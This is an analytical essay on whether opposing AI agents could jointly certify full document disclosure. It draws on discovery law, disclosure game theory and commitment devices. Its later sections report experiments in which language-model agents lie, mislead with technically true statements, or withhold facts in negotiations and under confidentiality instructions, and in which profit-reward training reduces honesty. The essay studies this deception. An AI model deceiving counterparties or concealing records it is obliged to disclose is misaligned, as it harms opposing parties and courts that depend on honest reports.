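# Can opposing AI agents be trusted to certify that both sides have disclosed everything?

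## What a joint certificate of full disclosure claims

Disclosure means giving records to someone with a right to see them. Lawsuits, divorces, company sales and some treaties require it. In nearly all of these, the party that holds the records also searches them and chooses which of the results to send. The recipient then has to decide whether to believe that nothing is missing.

A joint certificate is a statement by the representatives of both sides that each side has disclosed every relevant record it holds. Until recently, those representatives would have been lawyers. AI agents, programs built on large language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do much of the same work. ComplexDiscovery's *When agents act*, a trade article from spring 2026, describes agents on sale to litigation teams. These agents rebuild timelines from loose files, flag documents that a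 lawyer may be entitled to withhold, and draft review memos. It would be a fairly small further change for each side's agent to deal directly with the other's and for both agents to sign off on the result.

The two principals (the people, firms or states on whose behalf the agents act) have opposed interests. Each principal has a pool, which is all the records its agent searches for relevant material. The two sides agree in advance on a relevance standard, which defines the records each must disclose. Each agent searches its own principal's pool and sends the other side whatever meets the standard. The agents then question each other about apparent gaps, such as a missing attachment or a sales director's emails that stop in March. They send over anything further they find and attest together that neither side has held back a relevant record.

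Suppose two firms, A and B, are ending a joint venture and disagree about who owes what. Each holds 100,000 records, of which 1,000 are relevant to the other firm. Firm A's agent discloses 950 records, all of them relevant. Firm A's excluded pool, the records it did not disclose, then contains 99,050 records, of which 50 are relevant. If both agents sign the certificate now, those 50 records make it false.

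The certificate is false even though the search went well. Recall, the share of all relevant records that a party disclosed, is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. In *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, a podcast for litigators, Twigger says that recall of 70 to 80% has generally counted as defensible in American litigation. Firm A's agent could therefore far exceed that standard and still sign a false certificate, because it would be certifying that every relevant record was disclosed, while lawyers mostly promise only a reasonable search.

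Recall is also the right number to ask for, which is less obvious than it looks. In July 2026 the two sides in James v. Cerebras Systems, a copyright suit by authors against an AI chip maker, agreed a set of rules for document review by AI. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the rules include an expectation that no more than 3% of the documents the AI excludes will turn out to be relevant. Lawyers call this share the elusion rate. Firm A's is 50 in 99,050, or about 0.05%. But if Firm A had disclosed nothing at all, its excluded pool would have been the full 100,000 records with 1,000 relevant ones among them, for an elusion rate of 1%, and it would have passed. Where relevant records are rare, a low elusion rate is almost no evidence of a good search. (The Cerebras parties must report recall as well, so their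 cap does not stand alone.)

Even recall counts every record equally, so it is 95% whether the 50 missing records are copies of a meeting invitation or memos about a concealed debt. Records missed by accident would probably vary in importance, but if the agent chose which 50 to leave out, they are probably the ones most damaging to Firm A.

The records are hard evidence, meaning a party can show or hide them but cannot forge them. This is an idealisation for emails and spreadsheets, but a useful one, because it lets Firm B take the 950 records at face value and worry only about omissions. The certificate is different because nobody can produce a document that shows there are no other documents, and a dishonest agent can attest "that is all of it" in the same words as an honest one.

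### The formal claim

Call the pool of party i Sᵢ, where i is 1 or 2. Let Rᵢ be the records in Sᵢ that meet the relevance standard, and Dᵢ the records that the party disclosed. The certificate then states that

R₁ ⊆ D₁ and R₂ ⊆ D₂

or in words, that every relevant record in each pool is among those its holder disclosed. Recall is the size of Rᵢ ∩ Dᵢ divided by the size of Rᵢ, so the certificate amounts to a statement that recall is 100% on both sides.

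Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure*, use nearly the same set-up for one side of a lawsuit. Their defendant holds a set of documents, some of them relevant, and they call a procedure "correct" if the plaintiff ends up with all the relevant ones. They also require that the plaintiff see as few irrelevant documents as possible. Without this requirement the problem would be trivial, because Firm A could make its half of the certificate true by sending over all 100,000 records, along with its payroll, pricing and lawyers' advice. The difficulty comes entirely from Firm A's legitimate wish to keep the other 99,000 private. Dong and colleagues say their main challenge is convincing the plaintiff that nothing relevant is missing.

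Agents that sign the certificate are claiming that no record in the excluded pool is relevant. For Firm A, that claim covers 99,050 records, and a single relevant one would make it false. The 950 disclosed records don't prove that any excluded record is irrelevant, though they may be indirect evidence of whether disclosure is complete. An agent that discloses damaging records looks more candid than one that discloses only harmless ones, and an email that mentions a missing attachment suggests a gap. But a party that wants to look candid can choose which damaging records to disclose, and the disclosed records won't reveal a gap if they contain no trace of it.

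In a Californian case, Denise Rossi won a share of a lottery prize in December 1996 and filed for divorce in early January. LexPlug's *Rossi v. Rossi*, a case summary, records that she had the lottery's letters and cheques sent to her mother's address and left the winnings off her financial disclosure forms. The divorce settlement contained a warranty that each spouse had fully disclosed all property. In 1999, according to Quimbee's *Marriage of Rossi*, her former husband received a letter addressed to her that offered to buy out the winnings for a lump sum. *In re Marriage of Rossi* (Epstein, 2001) is the opinion on her appeal against an order that gave him all the winnings. The letter showed that the warranty was false. Checking her forms could not have shown this, because everything on them could have been accurate.

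Signing jointly is also odd because Firm B's agent signs both halves of the statement but has seen only D₁ from Firm A's side. It can vouch for its own search, but it can attest only that it asked what it could about Firm A's search and found no reason to object.

### Four links that can break

The certificate is true only if the pool of records is complete, the search found the relevant records in it, and the agent reported what it found. The second signature adds something only if the other side could have objected had one of those conditions failed. Each of these requirements can fail for quite different reasons and needs quite different remedies.

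The formula above does not test whether the pool is complete. Rᵢ includes only records from Sᵢ, so if Firm A's sales director kept thirty relevant messages on a private phone that nobody searched, R₁ ⊆ D₁ can hold even though Firm A has not disclosed every relevant record it holds. Rossi's cheques were outside the pool in the same way. Dong and colleagues handle this by assuming that the defendant first gives all its documents to a trusted third party. They defend this as a milder demand than the usual one, because a party that must hand over everything cannot claim it thought a document was irrelevant. That seems right for honest disagreements and for lawyers who skew their judgements of relevance, but it does much less about a party that never hands over the phone.

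Technology has advanced fastest in finding the relevant records. In Schulte v. LinkedIn, decided on 1 July 2026, LinkedIn used a generative AI tool to make the final decision on whether each document was relevant, with people checking samples. Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls it the first federal decision to accept such use, but notes that the plaintiffs never challenged the tool itself. They objected that LinkedIn had first run 25 search strings over its employees' files and given the AI only the documents that matched. The court allowed this, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown the strings to be deficient and partly because of cost. The files of just two of the nineteen employees came to about 800 gigabytes.

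Two filters used in sequence lose more relevant records than either does alone. Twigger makes this point about the Cerebras rules, which require each side to disclose any plan to combine methods. Suppose Firm A has 1,000 relevant records, keywords catch 90% of them, and the AI then recognises 90% of those. Firm A ends up with 810 records, or 81%, but someone who tested the AI only on the documents that passed the keyword filter would report recall of 90%.

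The search also depends on both agents interpreting the relevance standard in the same way. If Firm A's agent takes "records about the joint venture's losses" to exclude forecasts of losses, and Firm B's agent does not, there are two versions of R₁, and the certificate may be true of one and false of the other. Dong and colleagues assume that both sides can recognise a relevant document and that a court settles any dispute, but two agents attesting between themselves have no court to do this. A standard loose enough for both to sign comfortably may be too loose to be useful.

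Firm A's agent can fail to find a relevant record, or find it and not report it, and Firm B cannot tell from outside which happened. The agent may have found 950 relevant records and sent them all, or found 1,000 and sent 950. Better search software helps only in the first case. It might make the second worse, since an agent that has found everything knows exactly what to leave out.

Some withholding is lawful. For example, privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client. A relevance standard has to exclude such records, or the certificate will be false whenever a party has taken legal advice. But a party could then try to hide other records by claiming that they fall under an exception. On 30 November 2026, Amazon's cloud business announced legal agents that help assess privilege. It said that attorneys keep control of the decision, but Robinson (2026), in *AWS Quick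 legal launch pitches privilege assessment without accuracy figures*, found no error rate in the announcement.

What developers train agents to do for their principals also matters. *Loyal Agents* (2026) concerns training agents to protect a principal's interests when the other side lacks information. In one of its set-ups, a second model plays the counterparty, reads the agent's message, and lists any private information in it that would help against the principal. An agent that does well on this measure gives away nothing useful, which is desirable in a negotiator. Whether it would also withhold records that the other side is entitled to see is an empirical question. That possibility is a concern for anyone who plans to use the same agent for negotiation and disclosure.

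The other side can still object, but Schulte suggests that this power is limited. The plaintiffs asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its document error rate and the number of people checking the AI's work, and the court refused. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, explain that a party that wants to examine its opponent's review must point to a specific deficiency, and these plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents under review, 204,444. The rule has decent reasons behind it, since disputes about process can take over a case. But a party may need some evidence that records are missing before it can get the figures that would suggest they are. According to ComplexDiscovery, the opposing party also cannot inspect how an agent chose which documents to put first and which to set aside.

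The Cerebras rules, by contrast, require each side to disclose every prompt it gives its AI and to serve any change within three business days. The reviewers must also test a random sample of what the AI excluded. If Firm B's agent had all this information and still raised no objection, its signature would be some evidence that the other side had disclosed everything. Under the Schulte approach, the same signature would mostly mean that the agent had no information on which to base an objection. In either case, the agent might have had its own reasons for not objecting.

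### Where such certificates occur

In American civil discovery, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer or party to sign for that side's own disclosures after a reasonable inquiry. Plaintiffs sometimes also demand certification that discovery is complete, which McConnell (2019), writing from the defence side, calls "both an insult and a departure from the Rules." In company sales, the seller often warrants that it has told the buyer of every material liability, and a buyer that pays in its own shares may have to give a similar warranty in return. In treaty verification, the hard part is usually finding what a state has left off its declaration, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats checking declared computing and ruling out undeclared computing as separate tasks.

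The closest example comes from divorce. California's *Family Code section 2105* lets spouses skip their final declarations of disclosure if they both state under penalty of perjury that both have already disclosed everything material about their assets, debts and income. Ventura County Superior Court's *Waiver of Final Declaration of Disclosure* begins this statement with "I / WE DECLARE". Each spouse swears to the other's candour as well as their own, which makes this a joint certificate in the full sense. But spouses have usually shared a house and have some idea of what the other owns, whereas two AI agents that meet over a data link would have no such background.

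As of December 2026 there is no public sign of opposing AI agents jointly certifying disclosure in litigation, where one would expect to see it first. Private deals are harder to rule out. The Cerebras rules are the nearest practice, but they fall well short of joint certification. The parties agreed how each would use AI on its own documents, and the order, as Twigger quotes it, keeps legal counsel responsible for "the accuracy and completeness of all productions." *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that bargain for their users, with invented principals and a scripted counterparty, concludes that an agreement "does not certify faithful representation". Two agents' agreement on a common text is therefore weak evidence that either did its duty. With no working example to examine, we have to rely on what is known about why parties disclose, how agents behave under pressure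 to conceal, and how thoroughly outsiders can check documents that the other side may not read.

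## Why a party would disclose what hurts it

Firm A has a reason to hide the 50 records that would damage it. It may also have a reason to hand them over, because Firm B will draw conclusions from what it does not receive. Economists have modeled this since about 1980. In the simplest models, a party discloses damaging information even if it has no legal duty to do so and is not especially honest. The assumptions behind this result mostly do not hold for a joint certificate, but the result helps explain why opposed parties would volunteer bad news.

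### Silence as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published the basic argument in 1981, and economists now call it unravelling. Suppose the two firms dispute a fixed sum of money, and Firm A holds one record that proves what share of the sum it deserves, from 0 to 1. Firm B initially considers every share equally likely. Firm A can show the record or hide it, and Firm B will concede the share it then expects to be right.

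If Firm A always hid the record, Firm B would expect it to support a share of 0.5 and would concede that much. Firm A would then do better to show any record that supports more than 0.5. Once Firm B realises this, it takes silence to mean a share below 0.5, or 0.25 on average. Firm A then gains by showing any record that supports more than 0.25, so Firm B lowers its estimate to 0.125. This continues until Firm B takes silence to mean a share of zero. At that point Firm A will show even a record that supports a share of 0.05, because Firm B would otherwise assume something worse.

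Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves this for a salesman who has data about a product and earns more when the buyer orders more. The salesman cannot lie but can be vague, such as by saying the product "meets or exceeds" some standard. In every equilibrium except those where the buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the buyer.

The proof is short. Let x be the salesman's data, r(x) the report, and θ the quality of the product. The salesman could always reveal x exactly, and so never sends a report that makes the product look worse than the data would:

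E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x

The left side is the quality that the data imply, and the right side is the quality that the buyer infers from the report. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so the two sides have the same average. Since one side is never below the other, they must be equal in every case. No report makes the product look better than the data imply, so the salesman has concealed nothing relevant. Milgrom credits Grossman with essentially the same argument.

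Milgrom explicitly assumes that the buyer can verify both the product data and statements like "I have reported everything I know." This assumption is a problem for a joint certificate, which Firm B wants precisely because it cannot verify such a statement. The example of the disputed sum made the same assumption when it supposed that Firm B knew the record existed. Milgrom suggested making N random and impossible to verify, but did not pursue the idea.

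Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of these. AI agents ought to ease this limit, since they can read every record they receive.

Unravelling also needs a recipient who can respond to small differences. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2022), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, give the example of a buyer who will take a product with an add-on only if she expects the product's quality to be at least 0.75. Quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and in the simplest version the seller profits only from the add-on. Under full disclosure he sells it a quarter of the time. If he instead proves only whether quality is above or below 0.5, he sells it half the time, because products above 0.5 average 0.75 and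 she buys the add-on for all of them. A seller with quality of 0.9 has no reason to prove it because she already buys the add-on. Full disclosure is an equilibrium too, so the theory does not predict which of the two will occur. Like the buyer, a party choosing between settling and going to trial has few options.

A party may also have reasons to keep good news private. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) covers cases in which a party would rather not reveal everything about itself, because the other side would then offer terms only just good enough to keep it from walking away. The paper finds that a wide range of outcomes is possible in these cases, and that the party with the evidence can even end up worse off than if it had no way to disclose any. Firm A might be in this position if the accounts that show what it is owed also show how badly it needs the money.

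### When there may be nothing to disclose

Company managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's prospects. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explains that they do so because investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report.

Return to the disputed sum, but suppose Firm A holds the record only with probability q. Otherwise no record exists, and Firm A cannot prove that. Suppose also that Firm A shows any record above some threshold t and hides anything below it. Firm B can then meet silence for two reasons. With probability 1 − q there is no record, and the expected share is 1/2. With probability qt there is a record below the threshold, and the expected share is t/2. Weighting the two gives Firm B's belief after silence:

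b = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] / (1 − q + qt)

Firm A gains by showing any record above b and by hiding any record below it, so the threshold must be where t = b. Multiplying out gives

qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

| Probability that Firm A holds a record (q) | Threshold (t) | How often Firm A is silent | Share of silences that hide a record |
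|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

At q = 0.9, a Firm A whose record supports a share of only 0.1 stays silent and receives 0.24. Firm B knows that more than two thirds of silences are concealment, but treating every silence as concealment would be unfair to a Firm A that has nothing to disclose. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, show that the equilibrium belief is the harshest that any threshold could justify, so at q = 0.9 no threshold would justify a belief below 0.24.

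As q rises, Firm A discloses more, but the records it still hides are always the worst ones. The threshold also falls slowly because of the square root. For it to reach 0.01, Firm B would have to be about 99.99% sure that the record exists.

How sure Firm B can be that a record exists depends on the type of record. A firm with a bank account has bank statements, so if the March statement is missing, Firm B can reasonably assume the worst. But few firms have a memo in which a director admits to concealing a debt, so Firm B might put the chance of one at 5%. At q = 0.05 the threshold is 0.49, so Firm A can hide almost anything worse than average and lose almost nothing by staying silent. Unravelling is therefore strongest for routine records and weakest for surprising ones, which are often the ones that would change the outcome.

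AI agents might raise q somewhat. If Firm B knows that Firm A's agent has read all 100,000 records, Firm A can no longer plausibly suggest that it has the memo but never found it. It can still claim there is no memo, so better search can raise q only as far as the probability that the record exists.

A legal duty to disclose doesn't remove the problem either. Firms may still weigh the expected penalty against the benefit of silence, as they do in a later model by Dye (2013).

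### What an opponent adds

So far Firm B has only listened, but in a lawsuit both sides usually hold evidence and a judge decides between them. The hope behind adversarial procedure is that each side will produce whatever the other leaves out.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when a decision maker can rely on interested parties to disclose the facts. If the decision maker is sophisticated and knows what evidence to expect, competition between the parties may be unnecessary, because each party knows that its silence will be treated as a bad sign. If the decision maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce how much the decision maker needs to know in advance or understand about their motives. This is because a fact that hurts Firm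 A helps Firm B, so if both know it, Firm B will produce it.

Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, reach an even stronger conclusion about parties with directly opposed interests. In their model, each side commissions investigations, and the decision maker sees the results. For nearly all such preferences, the whole truth comes out in every equilibrium. Either side could reveal everything on its own, so in equilibrium neither does worse than under full revelation, and since one side's gain is the other's loss, neither does better. If some uncertainty remained, at least one side could exploit it to do better than under full revelation, so this would not be an equilibrium.

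Both results depend on what each side knows or can find out. Kartik and colleagues point out that most earlier work on competing parties, including that of Milgrom and Roberts, assumes that informed parties have identical information. In Ravindran and Cui's model, each side can investigate the whole question. They contrast this with earlier models in which each side can reveal only facts about itself and disclosure is incomplete. Joint certificates look much more like those models, since each firm's agent can search only its own firm's pool.

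Kartik and colleagues study parties with different evidence. Each party may or may not have a signal about the same question, and the signals are independent given the true answer. If neither disclosing nor hiding evidence carries a direct expense or penalty, adding a second party does not change how much the first discloses. At q = 0.9, Firm A's threshold stays at 0.24 whether or not Firm B also gives evidence, and whichever side Firm B is on. The judge still learns more from two parties than from one.

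Costs change Firm A's threshold for disclosure. Disclosing can take lawyers' time and expose trade secrets. Hiding can also be costly, mainly because someone may find out. In January 2015, for instance, the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. At q = 0.9, if disclosure costs Firm A a tenth of the disputed sum, its threshold rises from 0.24 to 0.35. If hiding costs a tenth instead, the threshold falls to 0.15. In both cases the judge takes silence to mean a share of about 0.25.

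A second party with evidence of its own changes how much Firm A hides. With a disclosure cost, a Firm A at the threshold has a record worth 0.35 and knows that silence makes it look worse than it is. It expects any further evidence to help it by pulling the judge towards the truth, so silence becomes more attractive and it hides more. With a hiding cost, a Firm A at the threshold has a record worth 0.15, and silence makes it look better than it is. It expects further evidence to count against it, so it hides less. Kartik and colleagues find that, with disclosure costs, the extra hiding can leave the decision maker worse off with two opposed parties than with one.

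Kartik and colleagues name litigation discovery as a setting where disclosure costs are likely to dominate. AI review should cut the cost of sorting and redacting documents, and a single party would then disclose more. With two parties, the effect is ambiguous because more disclosure by one makes the other more willing to stay silent, and the researchers give an example in which cheaper disclosure leaves the decision maker worse off. This risk disappears if hiding costs more than disclosing, because more disclosure by one party then encourages more by the other. This is a good reason to make concealment expensive before relying on rivalry between the parties to bring out the truth.

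These models assume that evidence cannot be forged, which fits the 950 records better than the certificate. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) is closer to the certificate, because its model lets two opposed sources lie, though each loses more the bigger its lie. In this model, a second source helps the recipient if that source would lose enough by lying. Otherwise it may add distortions of its own. Both sources report truthfully when the right decision is clear, and misreport only in an interval around the point where it changes. A recipient who is sceptical enough can do better with one source than with two. Better information for the recipient also may not raise overall welfare, which includes the sources' gains and losses. But this model also assumes that both sources observe the same facts, whereas Firm B's agent does not know whether Firm A's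 half of the certificate is true, so it has nothing specific to contradict.

How much opposition helps therefore depends on who else has seen the record. Firm A gains little by hiding emails between the two firms or minutes of joint meetings, because Firm B has its own copies. But Firm A may be the only party that knows about an internal memo. Rossi's husband had a strong reason to object to her disclosure forms, but he could not object until he received a letter about the lottery prize.

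In intermediate cases, Firm B might or might not have a copy. Suppose q = 0.9 and Firm B has copies of half of Firm A's records. When Firm A hides a damaging record, Firm B will produce its copy if it has one. If neither side produces anything, it is now more likely that there was nothing to produce, so the judge holds Firm A's silence against it less than before. Firm A's threshold therefore rises from 0.24 to 0.30, and it tries to hide more. But Firm B exposes half of what Firm A hides, so the chance that a record stays hidden falls from 22% to 13%. That is a smaller reduction than the 50% overlap might suggest, and opposition does not help at all with a memo that only Firm A has seen.

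Firm B may still have a trace of such a memo, perhaps an email that mentions it. The trace raises q for that record, possibly almost to 1, and the unravelling argument then applies. Firm B's agent can do more good by finding such traces than by being hostile in general.

### Who discloses first

Even when both firms would gain from a full exchange, neither may want to go first. Firm A cannot take a record back once Firm B has read it. Firm B could then withhold its own records, or choose what to disclose based on what it has learned.

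Suppose that when either Firm A or Firm B discloses, the other firm gains 3 and the discloser loses 2. If both disclose, each gains 1 overall. But whatever Firm B does, Firm A does better by 2 if it withholds, and the same is true for Firm B. Both firms therefore withhold and gain nothing, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

Firm A could disclose safely if it could commit to doing so only when Firm B does. Computer programs may be better than people at making such commitments. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code. If both players submit the same program, and it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, both cooperate and neither can gain by submitting a different program.

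*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends this idea to private information. Its main example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and the two countries go to war if country 2 refuses it. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little, and a strong country 2 fights. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Without that information, country 1 would not risk a surprise attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. After an inspection, it would know where to strike. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, so unravelling fails and war follows even though both countries could have disclosed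 everything.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a conditional commitment device, a rule that sets what its owner will disclose and do based on the contents of the other side's rule. Under its device, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1's device rules out an attack and accepts an agreed division for each level of strength. If every device matches the agreed set, all sides disclose and carry out the plan. If one side submits a different device, the others disclose nothing to it and punish it.

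They prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that leaves each party at least as well off as the punishment would. That includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Conditional disclosure matters because the devices in earlier work by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes disclosed unconditionally, which let a cheat exploit what it had learned about the party trying to punish it.

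A device that works only with exact copies of a particular set of programs is fragile, since two firms' agents would rarely run the same code. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also design a program that simulates the other side's program and cooperates if that program would disclose and cooperate in return. Two such programs could simulate each other forever. To prevent this, each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and a shared random signal makes them do so together. A cheat can exploit this unconditional cooperation, but can gain at most u × [1/(1 − ε)² − 1], where u is the largest payoff anyone can get in the game. At ε = 0.01, that is about 2% of u.

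The assumptions are demanding, and DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI systems met them at the time of writing. Each side must be able to read the other's device and confirm that it controls the other's behaviour. Otherwise, Firm A could show Firm B an honest program and run a different one. Reading a program could also expose private information stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest sending copies of both agents into a secure box that erases its contents if a copy tries to pass on something that another agent's device refused to disclose. An enclave might serve as such a box.

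Letting agents read each other's code does not guarantee good behaviour either. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner in which language-model agents played games with visible programs and both cooperated and deceived.

Another approach avoids shared code. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each agent proposes its next action, looks at the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit. The proposals bind only if every agent commits. In the prisoner's dilemma, this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, and the best one for both players. The two firms would each list what they will hand over, and the exchange would go ahead only if both accepted the lists. Something outside the agents has to enforce the bargain, and in the paper the simulated environment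 does this.

Punishment also has to hurt Firm A more than disclosure would. If Firm B has few records that Firm A wants, a threat to withhold them is weak, and Firm B would need another threat, such as going to court. Even that may not be enough to make Firm A disclose a memo that would lose it the whole case.

The hardest assumption for a joint certificate to meet is that a party that discloses proves all its private information at once. DiGiovanni and Clifton's model assumes this, so the other side's device can check that it has received everything. But if Firm A had 1,000 records and withheld the 50 worst, Firm B's device could check that the other 950 were genuine, but not that any were missing. It would treat its condition as met and release Firm B's records in return.

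## Whether AI agents report facts that hurt their own side

If Firm B's device cannot tell that the 50 worst records are missing, their disclosure depends largely on Firm A's agent, which found them. Suppose one is a memo about a concealed debt. The agent could make a false statement, such as "we hold no memo about that debt." It could mislead by selection, for example by presenting two optimistic board papers as the record of what the directors knew. Or it could send everything else and leave out the memo.

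An agent that withholds a fact and then signs the certificate has made a false statement. Requiring the signature would therefore be useful if agents readily withhold facts but are reluctant to lie. Several experiments from 2026 measure how often agents do each, but in settings where the other side had no right to the information.

### How often agents lie, mislead or stay silent

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), language models bargained over a supply contract. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product would be high or low. A high-demand buyer gains by appearing to have low demand, because a seller who knew the truth could hold out for more. In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each played both roles across 2,160 negotiations in total. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from a fourth company, then classified what each buyer message revealed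 about demand.

Buyers rarely lied about their demand, but high-demand buyers, who had a reason to lie, did so more often than low-demand buyers. On average, high-demand buyers were truthful about demand in 48.2% of their messages, deceptive in 4.0% and silent in 47.8%. Low-demand buyers were truthful in 52.1%, deceptive in 1.4% and silent in 46.5%.

The silences are harder to reconcile with the unravelling argument, in which low-demand buyers disclose their demand and sellers can therefore infer that silent buyers have high demand. Here both types were silent about equally often. A seller who started at even odds and received one message that didn't reveal the buyer's demand could raise its estimate of high demand only to about 51%. However, these figures are shares of messages, and a buyer that revealed its demand in the first round had little reason to repeat it, so the figures probably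 overstate how many buyers never revealed their demand.

Agents that were truthful about demand could still be untruthful about other things. Liang and Xu also used a model to compare both sides' public messages with their private reasoning. It flagged 14.1% of 13,023 turns for hiding or understating profit, and 9.4% for claiming a constraint that did not exist. No human validated these labels, and Liang and Xu call them exploratory.

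*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) looked at honesty more directly. Two copies of the same model haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The buyer had a maximum price, the seller had a minimum, and in some trials only one of them knew both limits. GPT-5.2 compared each conversation with the true limits and scored the informed agent from 0 to 4. An outright lie scored 0, a misleading but technically true statement scored 1, withholding information without lying scored 2, and higher scores required openness. The five models, two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Alibaba, each averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they alone knew both limits.

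How many of those statements count as lies depends on which model judges them. On a shared set of 640 trials, GPT-5.2 gave a 0 in 3% of its seller ratings, GLM 5.2 in 13% and Claude Fable 5 in 25%. GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2 ranked the experiments in almost the same order, so comparisons between agents are more reliable than any absolute rate of lying. The scale is also too lenient for certifying full disclosure. An agent can earn a 2 by keeping quiet about its price limit, which is acceptable in a market, but withholding a relevant memo would break the disclosure agreement.

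Misleading the other side did not get the agents a better price. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer still got 58 to 70% of the gains from trade, partly because uninformed buyers opened with tougher offers. Disclosure theory's arguments about penalties and incentives assume a party that weighs the consequences of concealment. These agents misled without that benefit, so a penalty that would deter Firm A might not deter its agent.

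Training can make agents less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for its own profit and none for deception. In the conditions they trained it for, its honesty score fell by about 0.35 as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. A developer that rewarded a litigation agent for good settlements might unintentionally make it less honest too.

### When the agent has a secret to keep

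In bargaining, an agent can usually say nothing and carry on. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) studies agents that are pressed to explain themselves. In a simulated company chat, the agents of two data scientists, Alice and Carol, must divide two tasks between them. One task requires working with a colleague, Bob, and private messages show that both women avoid him because of past harassment. Under the standard prompt, each agent must not reveal what its employee shared privately. Another agent chairs the discussion and keeps asking for "the actual obstacle."

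None of the prompts contain an instruction to deceive, but an agent trying to keep Alice away from Bob cannot give the true reason without revealing something confidential. It can refuse to explain, which stalls the discussion, or give in and accept the task.

Taraz and colleagues ran seven open-weight models ten times each, for 140 agents, of which 135 tried to avoid Bob. Language models labelled the agents' behaviour, and people reviewed those labelled as deceptive. Of the 135, 41 made false claims, such as that Alice was especially well prepared for the other task. Another 66 said only true things but passed off another reason as their real one. The remaining 28 did neither, mostly because they declined to explain. Eight of the 41 false claims were entirely invented. Most started from something true, such as a real past project, and drew a conclusion that the agent had already seen evidence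 against.

The researchers also varied the confidentiality instruction:

| Instruction | Revealed the secret | Made a false claim | Misled with true statements | Did not deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| General | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strict | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

(An agent could reveal the secret and also deceive, so the first column overlaps with the others.)

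Confidentiality instructions kept agents from revealing the secret but made deception more common. Firm A has good reason to tell its agent to protect legal advice and trade secrets, but the agent might follow that instruction and also mislead Firm B about why a file is missing. Telling agents never to lie on Alice's behalf barely helped, as about 30 of 100 made false claims with or without that instruction.

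Another fact in the scenario is more like Firm A's memo. Alice was unprepared for the task her agent was seeking, and the agent could read a private message in which she admitted it. Under the general instruction, only 17 of the 140 agents mentioned that she was unprepared, and some of those presented it as a reason to give her the task, as a chance to learn. Taraz and colleagues count mentioning it as a breach of her privacy, so the low figure is not evidence of misconduct. But the favorable presentation does suggest that an agent can report a damaging fact and still mislead people about what the fact implies.

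A model's record in one test also doesn't predict its record in another very well. GPT-5.6 Sol did not deceive in 11 of its 20 appearances in the main test. But in a variant where a colleague offered Alice a meeting that clashed with Bob's, it accepted the meeting and then cited it as a fixed commitment in 8 of 10 runs. Kimi K3's agents all deceived in the main test but rarely used this excuse in the variant.

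Taraz and colleagues read the reasoning of 38 agents that revealed the secret and found that something procedural had prompted each disclosure, such as a looming deadline or a direct yes-or-no question. This is mildly encouraging for certificates, because asking an agent to sign one is asking it a direct yes-or-no question. An agent that won't lie might then disclose the memo or refuse to sign, and Firm B would learn something either way.

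### Training an agent to keep quiet

Developers have commercial reasons to train agents that keep their principals' secrets. *Loyal Agents* shows how well this can work. During training, each reply earns a reward of

U − 0.5 × L

where U, from 0 to 1, is how far the reply advances the principal's task, and L is the share of the principal's private information that an opposing model can recover from it, weighted by how sensitive each item is. Suppose two replies advance Firm A's case equally well, and the debt memo is the only private item. A reply that conceals it scores up to 1, and one that reveals it scores at most 0.5. Nothing in the formula rewards an agent for giving the other side something it ought to have.

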